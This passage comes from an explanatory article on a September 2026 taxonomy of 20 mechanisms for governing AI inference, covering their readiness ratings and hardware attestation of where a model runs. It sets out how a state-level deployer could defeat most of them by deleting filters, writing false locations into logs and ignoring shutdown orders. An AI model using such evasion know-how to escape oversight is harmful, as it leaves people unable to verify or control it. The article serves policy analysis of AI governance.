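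If the approved software can't forward the notes, the hospital has strong evidence that the right model processed them in India with the filter in place. A large model runs on many chips, so the check has to cover all of them. The hospital also has to trust the chip's manufacturer and assume that nobody has extracted the secret key.

### How ready are these methods?

Ansari's September 2026 taxonomy covers 20 mechanisms for governing inference: six for monitoring, seven for verification and seven for enforcement. It rates each one's readiness on a four-point scale. "Currently deployable" means a major provider already uses the underlying commercial technology in production. "Near-term" means about two to three more years of work, and "requires R&D" means about five to ten. "Speculative" means the idea exists only in academic work.

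Fifteen mechanisms are currently deployable, two are near-term, two require R&D and one is speculative. The ratings most relevant to location are:

| Mechanism | Readiness | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Jurisdiction-bounded inference | Currently deployable | Providers already sell regional settings |
| Attested inference in protected hardware | Near-term | The hardware exists, but the main model services don't offer it to API customers |
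| Signed certificate for each output | Requires R&D | No provider sells a certificate that ties an answer to its input, model and hardware |
| Mathematical proof of each output | Requires R&D | Producing the proof is far too slow for the largest models |

A provider can restrict inference to one region today, but proving this to an outsider is harder. The top rating for jurisdiction-bounded inference means only that the settings are commercially available. The 20 mechanisms do not include delay-based checks of a chip's location.

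The near-term rating for attestation depends on which companies Ansari examined. Google and Amazon rent out protected hardware, but neither extended it to its main model service, and Ansari found no documented equivalent at OpenAI or Anthropic. The study doesn't cover Cohere, whose confidential service already offers some of this protection to customers willing to use its models.

### Why a state can defeat all twenty

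Ansari also asks who each mechanism could stop, combining three levels of resources with four roles: the developer, the deployer that runs the model, the user, and someone who retrains it. Against a deployer with a state's resources, 17 of the 20 mechanisms are inadequate and the other three are only partly effective.

Almost all the mechanisms work only if the deployer cooperates. A government with its own data center and a copy of a model can delete the filters, write false locations in the logs and ignore an order to switch the model off. Jurisdiction-bounded inference fails in this case because it is a setting on someone else's service.

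Attestation remains partly effective because a government can't produce a valid signature without stealing or compromising the keys that the hardware or its manufacturer uses, though a capable intelligence agency might manage that. Signing agents' actions is partly effective for the same reason. The third mechanism is limiting how many requests a customer can send, which Ansari credits because a deployer still needs a commercial platform to reach a large scale. This argument is less convincing because a state with enough chips of its own doesn't need the platform.

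A government can also refuse to connect its chips to a landmark or let the hardware report to anyone. Outsiders would then learn only that it has refused.

These ratings are largely one person's judgment. A second rater independently checked seven of the 20 readiness ratings and agreed exactly on five. On the other two, which concern signed agent actions and visible chains of thought, the second rater chose "near-term" where Ansari chose "currently deployable". Using the second rater's choices would lower the total in production from 15 to 13. Cohen's kappa, a standard measure of agreement, was 0.74 with near misses counted as partial agreement and 0.53 without. Neither number is very reliable with only seven ratings.

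The second rater checked readiness but not the 240 judgments about adversaries, some of which are odd. Ansari rates attestation as adequate against someone with moderate resources who retrains a model, but only partly effective against someone with fewer resources. A defense that works against a stronger opponent should normally work against a weaker one. The finding about states is more reliable than any single rating because it follows from who controls the machines.

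Ansari used documents saved in May 2026 from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Amazon, and left out Microsoft because its service largely repackages OpenAI's models. Leaving out Microsoft is reasonable for a study of what models can do, but Microsoft has its own regional settings, filters, logs and reviewers, so a customer asking where a model runs and who monitors it would get different answers from Microsoft and OpenAI.
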